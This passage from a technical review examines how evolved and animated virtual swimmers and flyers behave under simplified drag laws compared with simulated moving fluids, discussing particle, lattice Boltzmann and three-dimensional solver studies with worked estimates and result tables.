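The builder also has to choose and state a Reynolds number. The quadratic law contains no viscosity, so a creature that evolved under it has no Reynolds number until someone specifies the fluid's viscosity. In water, a 60-centimetre fish swimming at 0.2 metres a second has a Reynolds number of about 120,000. A solver needs less computation at 1,000, because the layer of slow fluid at the skin is thicker and can be simulated in less detail. But friction is relatively stronger at this lower Reynolds number, which alone might slow the creature.

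Simulating in two dimensions instead of three saves even more time, but it changes how water flows around a fin. A fin in a two-dimensional fluid is in effect infinitely wide, so water can flow past its front and back edges but not around its sides. Testing a creature that evolved in three dimensions in a two-dimensional solver therefore changes both the fluid model and the geometry. Also testing the creature in two dimensions under the drag law can separate the two effects.

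Researchers should report energy use along with speed. A creature that repeats the same joint angles might keep its speed in moving water but need twice the muscle work per metre, which a comparison of speeds alone would not show. They should also start measuring after several strokes, because a creature starting from rest makes its first stroke in still water, much as it does under per-face drag, and swims through its own wake only later.

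### Swimmers in a particle fluid

Usami, at Kanagawa University in Japan, studied swimming with a particle method that Koshizuka had developed for simulating fluids. *2003 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (Usami, 2003) summarizes work in which the swimmer was *Anomalocaris*, one of the largest animals of the Cambrian seas, which had a row of flaps along each side of its body. Usami represented the flaps as 14 pairs of plates, which became 14 straight lines in the two-dimensional simulation.

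Usami compared various chosen combinations of flap movements rather than evolving them, and a wave passing along the row gave the most speed for the energy used. Undulation also succeeded under simplified drag, but here the water around each flap could move and affect the other flaps.

Usami then lengthened the flaps step by step. Speed rose roughly in proportion to their length, while the ratio of speed to energy stayed constant. When the flaps became long enough to join into one continuous surface, both speed and that ratio jumped.

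Per-face drag would not predict this jump, because closing the last small gap adds only the force on a small strip of surface. Lengthening the flaps from 90 to 100 percent of the distance between them would add 11 percent to their area, whether or not they touched. The speed would change even less. For example, in the formula for a row of flippers that return edge-on, increasing the blade area from 0.9 to 1 times the body's frontal area raises the speed by only about 3 percent. The program might drop the drag on the flaps' edges once they touched, as Sims's rule for covered faces would, but the edges of thin flaps have very little area.

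A small gap can have a large effect in a moving fluid. When a flap pushes down, the pressure rises below it and falls above it, and water leaks through the gap. Once the gap closes, the surface can hold the pressure difference along its whole length and push the water backward as the wave passes. This probably explains the jump, although the report describes only the change in speed and energy.

The two-dimensional fluid probably exaggerated the effect, because water could cross from one side of the flaps to the other only through the gaps or around the two ends of the row. Water around a real *Anomalocaris* could also have spilled over the outer edges of its flaps, so closing the gaps would have blocked only part of the leak. The particles may also have made the jump more abrupt, since a gap narrower than a particle is effectively closed.

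The flaps of fossil *Anomalocaris* overlap, and Usami concluded that this shape evolved because it made movement more efficient. The simulation supports the idea that a continuous fin works better than separate flaps, but it can't show why the overlap evolved. *On the Hydrodynamics of Anomalocaris Tail Fins* (2018) describes the earlier simulations more cautiously, as suggesting a possible optimum when the flaps act as a single undulating fin, like those of skates and rays.

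In 2007, Usami used a hydrodynamic simulation to re-examine how a Sims-type creature swims. Usami concluded that the collective motion of the fluid was essential to the creature's movement, and that the physical properties of water tightly limit which bodies can swim. The first conclusion can only apply to realistic water, because Sims's own creatures swam in fluid that never moved. In the *Anomalocaris* study, a small change in shape made a large difference once the flaps met, which illustrates how water might constrain a body.

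The abstract of the 2007 study challenges the drag model in general, but it gives no speeds and doesn't describe the body or its strokes. It therefore doesn't show whether the creature swam faster or slower than under Sims's law, or whether a watersnake would do better than a paddler.

### Two swimmers in three fluids

Johnson, Philippides and Husbands (2019), in *Simulating soft-bodied swimmers with particle-based physics*, compared a drag model directly with moving fluids in two-dimensional simulations. They designed two swimmers by hand, one to push against the surrounding water and the other to squirt water out of its body.

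The first swimmer is a triangle with sides 2 metres long. Each side is made of two overlapping plates that slide past each other, so it can change length while staying flat. The left and right sides lengthen and shorten about 14 times a second, and the back side is a passive spring. Sensors at the two rear corners detect a chemical and shift the timing of the left and right sides, which steers the swimmer toward or away from the chemical's source.

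The jet swimmer consists of three slender triangles, each 3 metres long, hinged together at the tip. The spaces between them form two chambers open at the back. The hinges open and close the chambers in a smooth rhythm. Opening and closing both chambers together drives the swimmer straight ahead, and using only one makes it turn.

For the drag model, the researchers used a quadratic law by Sfakiotakis and Tsakiris with both normal and tangential drag, and made the normal coefficient ten times the tangential one. They also built a square tank of particles 20 metres across, and a smaller "cloud" of particles that follows the swimmer. The results differed sharply:

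| Fluid | Triangular swimmer | Jet swimmer | Time to compute 90 seconds of the triangle's swimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic drag | Turns but does not travel | Does not travel | Not given |
| Particle cloud | Travels and steers | Travels unreliably | About 40 seconds |
| Particle tank | Travels and steers | Travels and steers | About 11 minutes |

The drag model produced no forward movement because both swimmers used symmetrical strokes. The jet swimmer's chambers close as fast as they open, so the push from closing cancels the pull from opening, as with a flat paddle that moves out and back at one speed. The same happens when the triangle expands and contracts. Johnson and colleagues point out that an uneven rhythm, such as closing the chambers faster than they open, would restore the thrust.

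The jet swimmer can propel itself in a moving fluid without an uneven rhythm. Its chambers draw in water from all around the mouth as they open, but expel it mainly in one direction as they close. The backward momentum of the jet pushes the swimmer forward. The drag model leaves out this thrust.

Evolution under this drag law would discard both strokes, even though they work in the tank. Simplified drag can thus eliminate strokes that would succeed in water, in addition to the usual worry that it rewards strokes that would fail. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a drag model may therefore offer evolution fewer routes to efficient swimming. A re-optimization test might reveal this problem, but a replay test of the drag model's winners would not.

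Johnson and colleagues also ran the triangle with no fluid particles. It did not travel, so its forward motion in the tank came from the particles. It still turned when one side moved a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other, though more slowly than in the cloud, and it turned fastest in the tank. Turning alone is not evidence that a creature is using the water, because a body can rotate in empty space by changing shape in the right order, as a falling cat does.

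The cloud was a partial success. For one version of the triangle, the researchers made 40 runs in the cloud and 40 in the tank from the same starting positions. The paths differed, but the swimmer reached the chemical source in almost every run. The jet swimmer did badly in the cloud because the pressure was too low to fill its chambers reliably. Anyone who had replayed the jet stroke only in the cloud could have mistaken this fault in the simulated water for a fault in the stroke.

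The cloud's moving boundary could also drag particles along with the swimmer, creating a current that carried the swimmer further. To oppose this current, the program kept deleting particles at random and adding new ones ahead, but the added particles biased many of the swimmers' paths toward certain directions. Johnson and colleagues found that the triangle hardly disturbed particles more than about one and a half body lengths from its faces, so a moderately larger moving tank might avoid these problems with a reasonable amount of computation. Their preliminary results with a small moving tank were encouraging.

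### How watery the particles were

The fluid in the tank can move, but it is a rough model of water. The particles are 25 centimetres across, so only about eight fit side by side along a face of the triangle, which is too coarse to capture small vortices. Johnson and colleagues chose the particle size by trial and error, judging realism by eye.

The particles interact only by repulsion. When two of them overlap, the program gives the contact a weight of

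w = 1 − d/D

where d is the distance between their centres and D is their diameter. It adds up the weights of each particle's contacts to get a pressure, then pushes neighbouring particles apart. The simulation leaves out the engine's optional viscosity, so nobody can calculate a Reynolds number from the settings.

The swimmer is also far too heavy for its water. Its three corner weights and six plates together have a mass of about 4.5 kilograms. At the stated density, the same area of fluid particles has a mass of about 9 grams, or 18 grams if the two overlapping groups of particles double the density, so the triangle is at least 250 times as dense as the fluid. Fish are about as dense as water, so the triangle's inertia relative to its fluid is closer to that of an animal in air.

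This makes one result hard to interpret. When Johnson and colleagues slowed the triangle's beat from 14.32 cycles a second to 1, it stopped travelling, and they saw a parallel with the scallop theorem. But a heavy body also gains speed slowly, and at 1 cycle a second it completes only 90 strokes in a 90-second run, compared with nearly 1,300 at the faster rate. Low pressure between the particles could matter too. Repeating the test for the same number of strokes, with a lighter body and a known viscosity, would help distinguish between these explanations.

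A symmetrical stroke that gets no thrust from the drag law can get some from a fluid that moves. This main result is more secure because it doesn't depend on exact values. The tank does not show how fast either swimmer would go in real water or how much energy it would use.

### The case for keeping simplified drag

Nakamura and colleagues at Hokkaido University agreed with Usami that Sims had modeled the water too simply. In *Acquisition of Swimming Behavior on Artificial Creature in Virtual Water Environment* (Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011), they aimed to model it more accurately by adding buoyancy and drag to a physics engine rather than simulating the fluid.

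In *仮想水中環境における人工生物の遊泳獲得*, a Japanese paper on a flatfish-like swimmer, Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues (2009) considered particle methods impractical for evolving swimmers in real time. A particle method has to calculate the forces between particles and between the particles and the creature, which takes so much computing time that Usami's work had stayed in two dimensions. In another 2009 paper, *A Study on Animated Robot*, they rejected even an exact calculation of drag because it would require the pressure all over the body's surface.

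The first swimmer made by Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues, in an earlier paper also called *A Study on Animated Robot* (2008), did not reach its target. They blamed its shape, but the target was also 20 metres away. To reach it in time, the fish would have had to average about 2.4 metres a second, if each step lasted 1/60 of a second as in their later work. They then built a fish 80 centimetres long from four flat plates, moved the target to 3 metres away and nearly doubled the number of steps (Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009). This fish reached the target after 1,000 generations with a population of 15. It swam forward when its front joint was ahead of its rear joint in the cycle.

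The flatfish and a later spindle-shaped fish also evolved waves that travelled from head to tail. In both, the rearmost joint stopped moving, so the last two blocks acted as one longer paddle. Nakamura and colleagues thought this increased thrust. A replay could test whether locking the joint still helps in moving water.

*Acquisition of Swimming Behavior on Polymorphic Artificial Creature* (Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues, 2010) compared swimmers with two and four joints. Both bodies were 60 centimetres long and learned to swim toward a light 2 metres away. The four-joint swimmer used smaller, faster beats, which the researchers described as a more efficient way to produce thrust. But they scored the swimmers only on distance to the light and left energy use for future work. The drag model also omitted added mass, which may have favoured the faster beats.

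The argument about computing time is strong for the search itself. That experiment used 200 creatures for 300 generations, or up to 60,000 ten-second tests for each body. At the speed of Johnson and colleagues' two-dimensional tank, these tests would take about 51 days on one processor core. The cloud would cut this to about three days, and running many tests in parallel would shorten it further. A detailed three-dimensional solver would need far more time.

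Computing time is a weaker reason not to replay the winner, since a single ten-second test in the tank would take little more than a minute. Furukawa and colleagues cite a slower rate of four to seven minutes of computing per frame. At that rate and 30 frames a second, a search of 2,000 such tests would take more than four years, but one replay would take only 20 to 35 hours.

Furukawa and colleagues also argue that a qualitative fluid model is preferable to an accurate one if the results are practical enough. This is reasonable for animation, because viewers can judge the result by looking at it. Ventrella made a similar choice in *Sexual Swimmers*. The head-to-tail waves of Nakamura and colleagues' fish look like those of real fish, but undulation works under many drag laws, so the resemblance is little evidence that the model is accurate enough for other purposes.

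Nakamura and colleagues assumed that lift, shear and vortex forces were small for their creatures. They did not list added mass, which was probably not small. The two- and four-joint swimmers were 20 centimetres deep, a third of their length. By the earlier estimate from Lighthill's theory, a body of those proportions would get about three quarters as much thrust from added mass as from drag. The estimate is only rough for a few hinged blocks, because it assumes a smooth wave of a particular steepness. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that drag alone is enough.

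Accuracy matters more when researchers use the model to compare designs. Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Virtual Fluid Environment to Behavior Ability for Artificial Creature*, studied how a winged creature behaves in virtual air and water. Nakamura, Suzuki and colleagues (2012), in *Relation between Morphology of Artificial Creature and Behavioral Ability*, used an approximate fluid to study how body shape affects movement. The Anomalocaris result is a reason for caution in this kind of work, because the most important change in shape would barely affect the forces in a per-face drag model.

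In 2009 and 2010, Nakamura and colleagues listed a comparison with real swimmers as future work. Furukawa and colleagues checked their drag law against a finite-element solver, but they used a fixed rectangular object, not a moving creature. Very few creatures have been tested under both simplified drag and simulated water. Johnson and colleagues tested two swimmers in both, but neither was evolved, and speeds under both conditions are not available for Usami's Sims-type creature. Tan and colleagues came closer to a re-optimization test by optimizing animated swimmers with and without simulated water.

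## Optimizing animated swimmers with and without simulated water

An animator wants a swimmer that looks right and reacts to its surroundings, without posing it in every frame. Surface forces are often good enough for this, and they need little enough computing that the animator can change a stroke and see the result at once. Simulated water takes far more computing, but it adds wakes and currents that push back on the swimmer. Animators have used both methods, so their work includes some of the few searches run in moving water.

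### Fish that learn to use their muscles

The artificial fishes of Terzopoulos, Tu and Grzeszczuk swim by contracting simulated muscles. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *Artificial Fish*, a summary of the project, the rear muscles drive the tail and the front ones turn the body, as in most real fish. Small programs called motor controllers each handle one task, such as swimming forward or turning left, so the fish's behaviour program can issue a simple command instead of timing every muscle.

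Tu and Terzopoulos tuned the first controllers by hand. Grzeszczuk and Terzopoulos automated the tuning in 1995. *Layered Dynamic Control for Interactive Character Swimming* (Yang, Laszlo and Singh, 2004) describes their method as stochastic optimization in the frequency domain. In this kind of search, the program builds each muscle's signal from sine waves, randomly changes their strength and timing, and favours changes that improve the score. A few sine waves can be described with only a few numbers, and they always produce a smooth rhythm. The animator no longer has to work out how a fish swims, but has to accept whatever stroke scores best in the simulated water.

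The force formula that Tu and Terzopoulos published for their artificial fishes is linear in velocity, but some later papers describe it differently. *Going with the Flow* (Soliman, Padilla and colleagues, 2024) lists the fishes among models whose force grows with the square of speed. *Creature Control in a Fluid Environment* (Lentine, Grétarsson and colleagues) introduces a squared-velocity force as similar to the one used for the fishes.

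The difference in drag law affects which strokes a search can find. On a body held still, a flat tail that sweeps out fast and returns slowly gives net thrust only under the quadratic law, but a fish that bends in a travelling wave can swim under either law. Fishes rebuilt from the later descriptions would therefore swim at different speeds from the originals, and perhaps with different strokes.

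### A human swimmer in smooth water

Yang and colleagues wanted a swimming human figure that a user could steer with a mouse. Their swimmer has 16 rigid blocks and 39 ways to bend. At each joint, a controller acts like a spring and damper that pull the limb toward a target pose.

The water model is more detailed than plain per-face drag. For each polygon of the skin that faces the flow, the program calculates drag and lift of size

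f = ½ C(α) ρ aₙ vₙ²

Here aₙ is the polygon's area as seen from the front, and C(α) is a drag or lift coefficient that depends on the angle of the flow. The coefficients come from measurements on a long, thin plate. The program adds buoyancy and a friction force proportional to tangential velocity. It also makes the water near the swimmer move at a set fraction of the swimmer's velocity. This roughly imitates the water a body drags with it, but the swimmer leaves no wake.

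Yang and colleagues did not optimize the strokes. They posed the breaststroke, front crawl and treading water from descriptions in a swimming manual, then added two layers of corrections. Once per stroke, the program blends in changes that turn the swimmer toward the target. Throughout the stroke, it adjusts the reach of the arms and the angle of the palms, which face the flow when the swimmer needs more force and turn edge-on when it needs less.

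This simple scheme works because a swimmer that pushes in the wrong direction only drifts off course and can correct this on the next stroke, so the controller doesn't have to plan the whole path in advance. Mistakes are harder to recover from in walking, because a misplaced foot may cause a fall and contact with the ground changes the forces abruptly. In a cross-current, the swimmer drifted away when it used only the basic stroke. The once-per-stroke corrections kept it facing the current, and the continuous ones gave it enough thrust to follow its target more closely.

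Some of this tolerance comes from the water model. Yang and colleagues note that real fluids can be quite turbulent, while their steady-flow model produces smooth forces. A controller that relies on smooth forces might perform worse in the vortices from its own last stroke.

The model produced low thrust, which Yang and colleagues call its biggest drawback and attribute to water that the swimmer can't set in motion. The force formula may also be partly responsible. Measured plate coefficients are normally defined using the plate's whole area and full speed, so they already include the effect of its angle. If the model's coefficients are defined this way, using the frontal area and normal velocity counts the angle again. For a hand at 30 degrees to its path, the frontal area is half the full area and the squared normal velocity is a quarter of the squared speed, so the formula would give only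 an eighth of the measured force.

The swimmer also struggled in a very dense fluid, which Yang and colleagues attributed to greater drag. Density raises thrust and drag equally under this formula, so the joints were probably too weak to complete the stroke. Because the swimmer followed a fixed sequence of poses, it could not switch to a smaller or slower stroke, as an optimizer could have done.

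### Human strokes in moving water

Kwatra, Wojtan and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid Simulation with Articulated Bodies*, put recorded human motion into a fluid solver with two-way coupling. Their program calculates the acceleration each body part needs to follow the recording, estimates the forces and torques that would produce it, and applies them at the joints. They demonstrated crawl, backstroke, breaststroke and butterfly.

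This in effect replays strokes that already work in real water. If a recorded crawl fails to move the simulated swimmer, the fault is probably in the solver, the body or the recording, because people do swim that way. An evolved stroke can't provide this check because it isn't known to work in real water. So replaying a few human or animal strokes would be a sensible way to test a solver before using it to judge virtual creatures.

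The water responds to the swimmer, but the animator still has to supply the motion, and the swimmer can't change it. Lentine and colleagues object that a character with predefined motion cannot react when the flow changes. In the extreme case, where the swimmer pushes the water but the water doesn't push back, the swimmer would move the same way through giant waves as through a calm sea.

Lentine and colleagues optimize the swimmer's motion during the simulation. At each decision, the program bends one joint slightly in one direction, simulates one step of the body and fluid together, and calculates a score. It then restores the original state and tries the opposite direction. The difference between the two scores shows which way to move the joint. After testing every joint, the program moves them all by an amount that reflects the creature's strength and advances the real simulation.

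Because the search runs two trials for each way a joint can bend, a swimmer with five simple hinges needs ten trial steps as well as the real one. Simulating the fluid therefore takes 11 times as much computation if the program searches at every step. Lentine and colleagues ran the search less often in some examples, which made the creatures react more slowly. Testing in only one direction would have nearly halved the computation, but it biased the results too much to be usable.

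The score can reward high or low drag, high or low lift, or low muscle effort. One five-jointed swimmer propelled itself by maximizing drag in the power phase of each stroke and minimizing it in the recovery phase. Because the program optimizes only one step ahead, the score gives no credit for pulling a limb back now to push harder later. The alternating goals therefore determine much of the stroke's structure, and the optimizer finds the joint motion.

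Lentine and colleagues also compared the surface force with simulated air, using a block hinged to a fixed square in a steady wind. Under the surface force, the block settled after 42 frames when maximizing drag, 68 when minimizing drag and 51 when minimizing effort. In simulated air, it settled after 56, 50 and 30 frames, respectively. Simulating the air slowed one search and sped up two, so optimization is not always harder in a realistic fluid. But the test only required finding a good pose, and a swimming stroke depends much more on how the fluid moves from one moment to the next.

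Surface drag can't be added to a fluid solver because the drag formula would give no force. Fluid can't flow through a solid, so the fluid touching a surface has the same normal velocity as the surface, and the relative normal velocity in the formula is zero. Lentine and colleagues therefore compute the force from the fluid's pressure. Their solver leaves out viscosity, so it has no skin friction and their swimmers have no Reynolds number.

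### Six creatures optimized in simulated water

In *Articulated swimming creatures* (2011), Tan, Gu and colleagues searched for complete strokes in a moving fluid. Their program simulates the body and fluid together by solving one system of linear equations at each step. The equations make the accelerations of the fluid and body match where they touch and keep the fluid incompressible.

The body is fixed. Each way that a joint can bend follows a periodic function of time. *Articulated Swimming Creatures* (2011), a page of readers' reviews from the University of British Columbia, identifies this function as a sine wave. A sine wave generally needs an amplitude, a frequency, a timing and a centre angle, so a creature with ten joints has at most 40 numbers to optimize. Sims's search also had to find the body and the wiring of its neurons.

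Tan and colleagues found these numbers by covariance matrix adaptation, a method of evolution that learns which changes go well together. It starts with a guess m, a list of all the numbers that define a stroke, and generates a batch of candidates around it:

xₖ = m + σyₖ

Here σ sets the size of the changes, and each yₖ is a random list of changes drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. A table of numbers called the covariance matrix, C, gives the distribution its shape. The program tests all the candidates, ranks them and moves m to a weighted average of the best. It then updates the matrix, which in simplified form becomes

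C′ = (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

The sum is over the successful changes, wᵢ is the weight of each, and c sets how quickly the influence of earlier rounds fades. If good strokes tend to combine a larger amplitude with a lower frequency, new candidates will tend to vary the two together in the same way. The full method also tracks the direction in which m has been moving and adjusts σ.

The method uses only the ranking, so it needs no formula for how a small change in the stroke affects the water. This suits a fluid solver, whose results can be noisy. It also means the method will exploit a faulty fluid model as readily as Sims's evolution did.

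A creature scores higher for swimming straight while staying within an energy budget. According to UBC, Tan and colleagues set the budget by hand. The choice can change the stroke, because a small budget favours gentle movement over the thrashing that a large one allows. Tan and colleagues also optimized turning strokes in advance, and the program switches between these and the straight stroke so that the swimming creature can follow a path.

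Tan and colleagues tested a clownfish, an eel, a sea turtle, a manta ray, a frog and an invented creature. They judged that each animal's stroke matched the real one well and that the invented creature's was plausible. The strongest evidence is for the clownfish and the eel, whose vortex trails agreed with laboratory data, according to one of the UBC reviews. No such data existed for the others. Another reviewer did not find the motions very realistic and thought the team should have compared them with real footage.

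Tan and colleagues ran the same experiments in a much simpler fluid, according to UBC. They may have re-optimized all six creatures in it, but the reviews have no speeds or details about which strokes changed, and it's unclear from them whether the simpler fluid was a per-face drag law. The comparison isn't in the abstract.

The earlier force estimates, which assume a smooth wave and simple paddles, suggest how per-face drag would affect these creatures, but they are predictions, not results from the six models. The eel should change least, because undulation works under many drag laws and a shallow tail gets little thrust from added mass. Lighthill's theory puts added-mass thrust at about 15 percent of drag thrust for a tail a fifteenth as deep as the body is long. For a clownfish with a tail a third as deep as its body is long, the figure is about 77 percent, so it should lose more speed.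 The turtle and the manta ray can get lift from fins held at shallow angles, and a drag law would probably push the search toward steeper angles. The frog could keep its kick if its feet turn edge-on for the return stroke.

Using sine waves also rules out kicking fast and returning slowly, the stroke that depends most on the quadratic law, because a joint that follows a sine wave takes as long to move out as to move back. The creature has to turn a blade, pass a wave along its body or use its own recoil instead. Even if all six strokes had barely changed between the two fluids, we could conclude little about Sims's creatures, because their neurons could produce uneven rhythms.

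### An eel evolved in a three-dimensional solver

Five years earlier, two researchers at ETH Zurich had used covariance matrix adaptation in a three-dimensional solver to evolve the stroke of an eel. They kept the eel's body the same and varied only five numbers, four for how sharply it bends at different points and one for how the timing of the bending shifts from head to tail. One search maximized efficiency and the other speed. The Reynolds numbers were between about 2,400 and 3,900.

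| Eel's stroke | Swimming speed, body lengths per cycle | Swimming speed divided by wave speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference stroke, two-dimensional | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Reference stroke, three-dimensional | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Evolved for efficiency | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Evolved for speed | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The fast eel kept the front half of its body almost straight and whipped its tail. Nearly all of its thrust came from the last fifth of the body. The efficient eel also got useful thrust from the middle, and it needed 1.6 times less energy to cover the same distance. In both eels, the front two fifths of the body produced only drag.

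Producing most of the thrust with the tail suits a fluid with added mass, whereas under per-face drag it also helps to move the rest of the body in a wave. But the tail moves faster than the rest of the body, so a drag law would concentrate some of the thrust there too. Evolving the same five numbers under the quadratic law would show how much of the difference comes from the water.

The fast search also shows that a good fluid model doesn't guarantee a natural stroke. When the score rewarded only speed, the search produced fast but rather unnatural motions. The researchers then penalized high average and peak power because real muscles have limits. An odd-looking stroke under per-face drag may therefore result from a score that leaves out effort, and a builder should correct the score before blaming the drag law.

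The reference stroke was 35 percent faster in two dimensions than in three, so a two-dimensional replay could make an evolved swimmer look much faster than it would be in real water.

The simulated eel is a good but imperfect benchmark. Both evolved speeds fall within the range measured in real eels, 0.26 to 0.5 body lengths per cycle, and the wakes have the same sideways jets. But the simulated jets moved at 75 to 90 percent of the swimming speed, compared with 20 to 40 percent in experiments. The simulated eel also swept its tail too widely for its speed. The researchers suggested that the low Reynolds number and fixed beat frequency might explain this. The real eels had Reynolds numbers 5 to 30 times as high.

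Each search took 460 tests of about three hours, or roughly eight weeks of computing on one workstation. To save time, the researchers used a coarse grid of 70,000 cells during the search and then checked the best results on a finer one. The same method would suit evolved block creatures, as long as the best few rank the same on the finer grid.

### Soft bodies in a lattice fluid

Graphics processors have since made such searches much faster. In *Learning to Control Free-Form Soft Swimmers* (2025), Hu, Qu and colleagues trained soft swimmers in a few hours on a grid of 128 × 128 × 512 cells, about 8.4 million. They simulated the fluid with the lattice Boltzmann method, which tracks how much fluid moves in each of a few fixed directions at every grid point. At each step the fluid streams to neighbouring points and collides there, so a graphics processor can update the points in parallel instead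 of solving for pressure across the whole grid at once.

Instead of predefined muscles, the swimmers have control points that the program places throughout the body. Each point can shift and rotate the shape that nearby material springs back to. The resulting forces are internal, so they can't push the body along by themselves. Hu and colleagues checked this by removing the fluid interaction, much like the test for momentum errors in a block creature. A neural network controls the points and is trained by reinforcement learning to swim forward.

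Six of the 12 bodies tested were modelled on living things, and six were abstract shapes. The table gives half of the scores, which reflect distance swum. A score under 0.3 means no visible progress.

| Body | Learned control | Best of the comparison controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | 10.34 | 11.96 |
| Eel | 6.26 | 13.2 |
| Jellyfish | 23.43 | 18.85 |
| Turtle | 8.67 | −1.18 |
| Octopus | −0.03 | 0.15 |
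| Torus | 15.05 | −0.07 |

Ten of the 12 bodies learned to swim. The torus twisted into a figure of eight and then rotated, a stroke that few animators would think of. The jellyfish alternated contractions in two perpendicular directions instead of closing its whole bell at once, and it beat a controller designed by experts. But the eel scored less than half as much as an eel with simpler muscles that the program laid out automatically. All the controllers ran in the same simulated water, so poor control can prevent a good stroke from being found even when the fluid model is right, and a re-optimization test can fail for the same reason.

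Adding a small penalty for energy use changed the clownfish's stroke and roughly halved the energy it used, while reducing the distance it swam by only 7 percent. The fish swam 1.68 metres using 433 joules without the penalty, and 1.57 metres using 211 joules with it. A search that rewards only distance, like Sims's, may therefore produce swimmers that use much more energy to go slightly farther.

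Hu and colleagues report that their solver captures details of swimming that a simplified fluid model fails to capture. They also argue that simplified fluids make jellyfish pulsation intrinsically difficult to learn. This fits the jet swimmer of Johnson and colleagues, which moved in a particle-based fluid but not under drag. However, Hu and colleagues' main results compare different controllers in the same fluid, so they don't show how far the clownfish or the torus would swim under per-face drag.

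The bodies were also fixed. Hu and colleagues say that optimizing shape and control together in three-dimensional water remains a challenge. Their training times suggest that re-optimizing the control of a few of Sims's creatures is now practical, but that repeating the full search over thousands of bodies would still take a lot of computation.

### Adding lift and added mass without simulating the water

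Some recent animation models are as fast to compute as surface-force models but include more of the physics. *Motion from Shape Change* (Gross, Soliman and colleagues, 2023) takes a sequence of body shapes from the animator and calculates how the body must travel and turn as it changes shape.

For tiny swimmers, Gross and colleagues assume that energy lost to viscosity governs the motion. With a linear law, the idea is to choose the body's velocity and rotation at each moment so that

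Σ A(cₙvₙ² + cₜvₜ²)

is as small as possible. The sum covers all the surfaces, vₜ is the tangential velocity, and cₙ and cₜ are the drag constants for the two directions. At the minimum, the forces and torques on the body cancel. The result is per-face drag with tangential resistance added and the body's inertia removed.

Their model can also handle motion dominated by inertia, such as a falling cat turning over in the air. In either case, the same sequence of shapes takes the body to the same place whether it plays quickly or slowly, and the body stops as soon as its shape stops changing. This makes the results predictable for an animator, but a swimmer can't glide between strokes or gain anything from a fast kick. According to Soliman and colleagues, the 2023 model also ignores correct physical scaling.

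Soliman and colleagues restored these effects in 2024. From measurements on rowing oars, they approximated the lift coefficient of a flat plate as sin 2α and its drag coefficient as 2 sin²α, where α is the angle between the plate and its path. The two forces then combine into a single push at right angles to the plate:

F = −ρA|v|vₙ n

This formula adds lift to the quadratic law just by replacing one normal speed with the full speed, which changes |vₙ|vₙ to |v|vₙ. The force on a plate at 10 degrees to its path rises from 3 percent of the broadside force to 17 percent. The best angle for a sculling blade on a body held still falls from about 55 degrees to 45.

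Adding lift also puts the watersnake well ahead of the paddler that returns its blade edge-on, although the two were almost level under quadratic drag. For a snake ten times as long as it is wide, with the same wave as before, a rough force balance gives a swimming speed of about 0.6 of the wave speed, up from 0.40 under the quadratic law. The paddler stays at 0.41 of its blade speed, because a blade moving exactly broadside or edge-on has no lift. The snake's new speed is also closer to that of the eel in the Zurich solver, which swam at 0.55 to 0.63 of its wave speed. The snake's wave and body differ from the eel's, and the formula leaves out friction, so the estimate is probably a little high.

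To model added mass, Soliman and colleagues treat each patch of skin as if it carried a layer of fluid when it moves along its normal. The layer has mass ρδA, where δ is its thickness. They choose δ from the body's shape so that the model matches the textbook added mass for simple bodies. For a sphere of radius R, the added mass is half the mass of the displaced fluid, so the layer must be R/2 thick. For a long cylinder of radius R moving sideways, it must be R thick.

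This would be useful for evolving creatures, because the program can calculate the added mass of any new body from its surface, without the user supplying a table of values. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of patches. But δ is a single thickness for the whole body, so it can't be right for both a thick trunk and a thin fin. A search might find shapes that benefit from a large error.

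| Model | Added to normal drag | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Lift, friction, buoyancy, some water carried along | Added mass, wake |
| Gross and colleagues | Tangential resistance, or inertia instead of drag | Gliding, effects of speed, wake |
| Soliman and colleagues | Lift, added mass, an outside current | Friction, wake |

None of the three includes a wake. In Soliman and colleagues' model, an outside current can carry a leaf, but the leaf can't disturb the current. Each flipper in a row would therefore still push on water undisturbed by the others.

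*Inverse Geometric Locomotion* (Becker, Gross and Pauly, 2025) starts with a desired motion and searches for a sequence of shapes that produces it in a geometric model of locomotion. The animator can specify a destination instead of designing a stroke, but the search can exploit the model's errors, as it can in any simulated fluid. For evolved creatures, a reasonable compromise would be to search using a model that includes lift and added mass, then run the best few strokes in a full fluid solver.

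## Evolving flyers on surface forces

A simulated fish can swim convincingly using only surface drag, even if it swims too slowly. A flyer tolerates less error because its wings must also support its weight. Some researchers have evolved flyers using drag alone, while others have added lift formulas for aircraft wings. In both cases, the creature's wingbeats don't move the simulated air.

### Carrying weight and keeping balance

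A swimmer with a poor stroke still moves, though slowly, so evolution can improve it a little at a time. A flyer whose wings support only half its weight falls 10 metres to the ground in about two seconds, so the test ends early and provides little information to guide the search.

Air is about 800 times less dense than water and provides almost no buoyancy. Under the quadratic law, a wing has to move nearly 30 times as fast as a fin of the same size to produce the same force. Forward speed also matters more for a flyer than for a fish. *Realistic Modeling of Bird Flight Animations* (Wu and Popović, 2003) points out that a bird must keep counteracting gravity, so the same manoeuvre can need drastically different wingbeats at different speeds. A program that has found good wingbeats for two speeds can't simply average them to get one for a speed in between.

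Balance is just as difficult. Shim and Kim note that a swimmer can travel in almost any position, whereas a flyer has nothing to stand on. If it rolls onto its side, its lift points sideways and it drops. They had tried and failed to control flapping with neural networks, and they blamed this instability.

A better air model would not remove the problem. *Active and passive stabilization of body pitch in insect flight* reports that simulated flies, bees and moths pitch back and forth in growing swings, whether the simulation solves the Navier–Stokes equations or uses simplified forces. When a hovering insect tips forward, it starts moving forward, and its wings meet more drag on the forward sweep than on the backward one. In many insects the wings sit above the centre of mass, so this extra drag tips the body backward.

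### Flapping on drag alone

Furukawa and colleagues built their flyers from a unit consisting of a body and two flat wings, each on a hinge that moves only up and down. Their program divides each wing into patches and applies the quadratic law to the side that advances into the air. The wing can't turn edge-on, so the downstroke pushes the creature up and the upstroke pushes it down. These pushes cancel unless one stroke is faster, so the wings must beat down faster than up.

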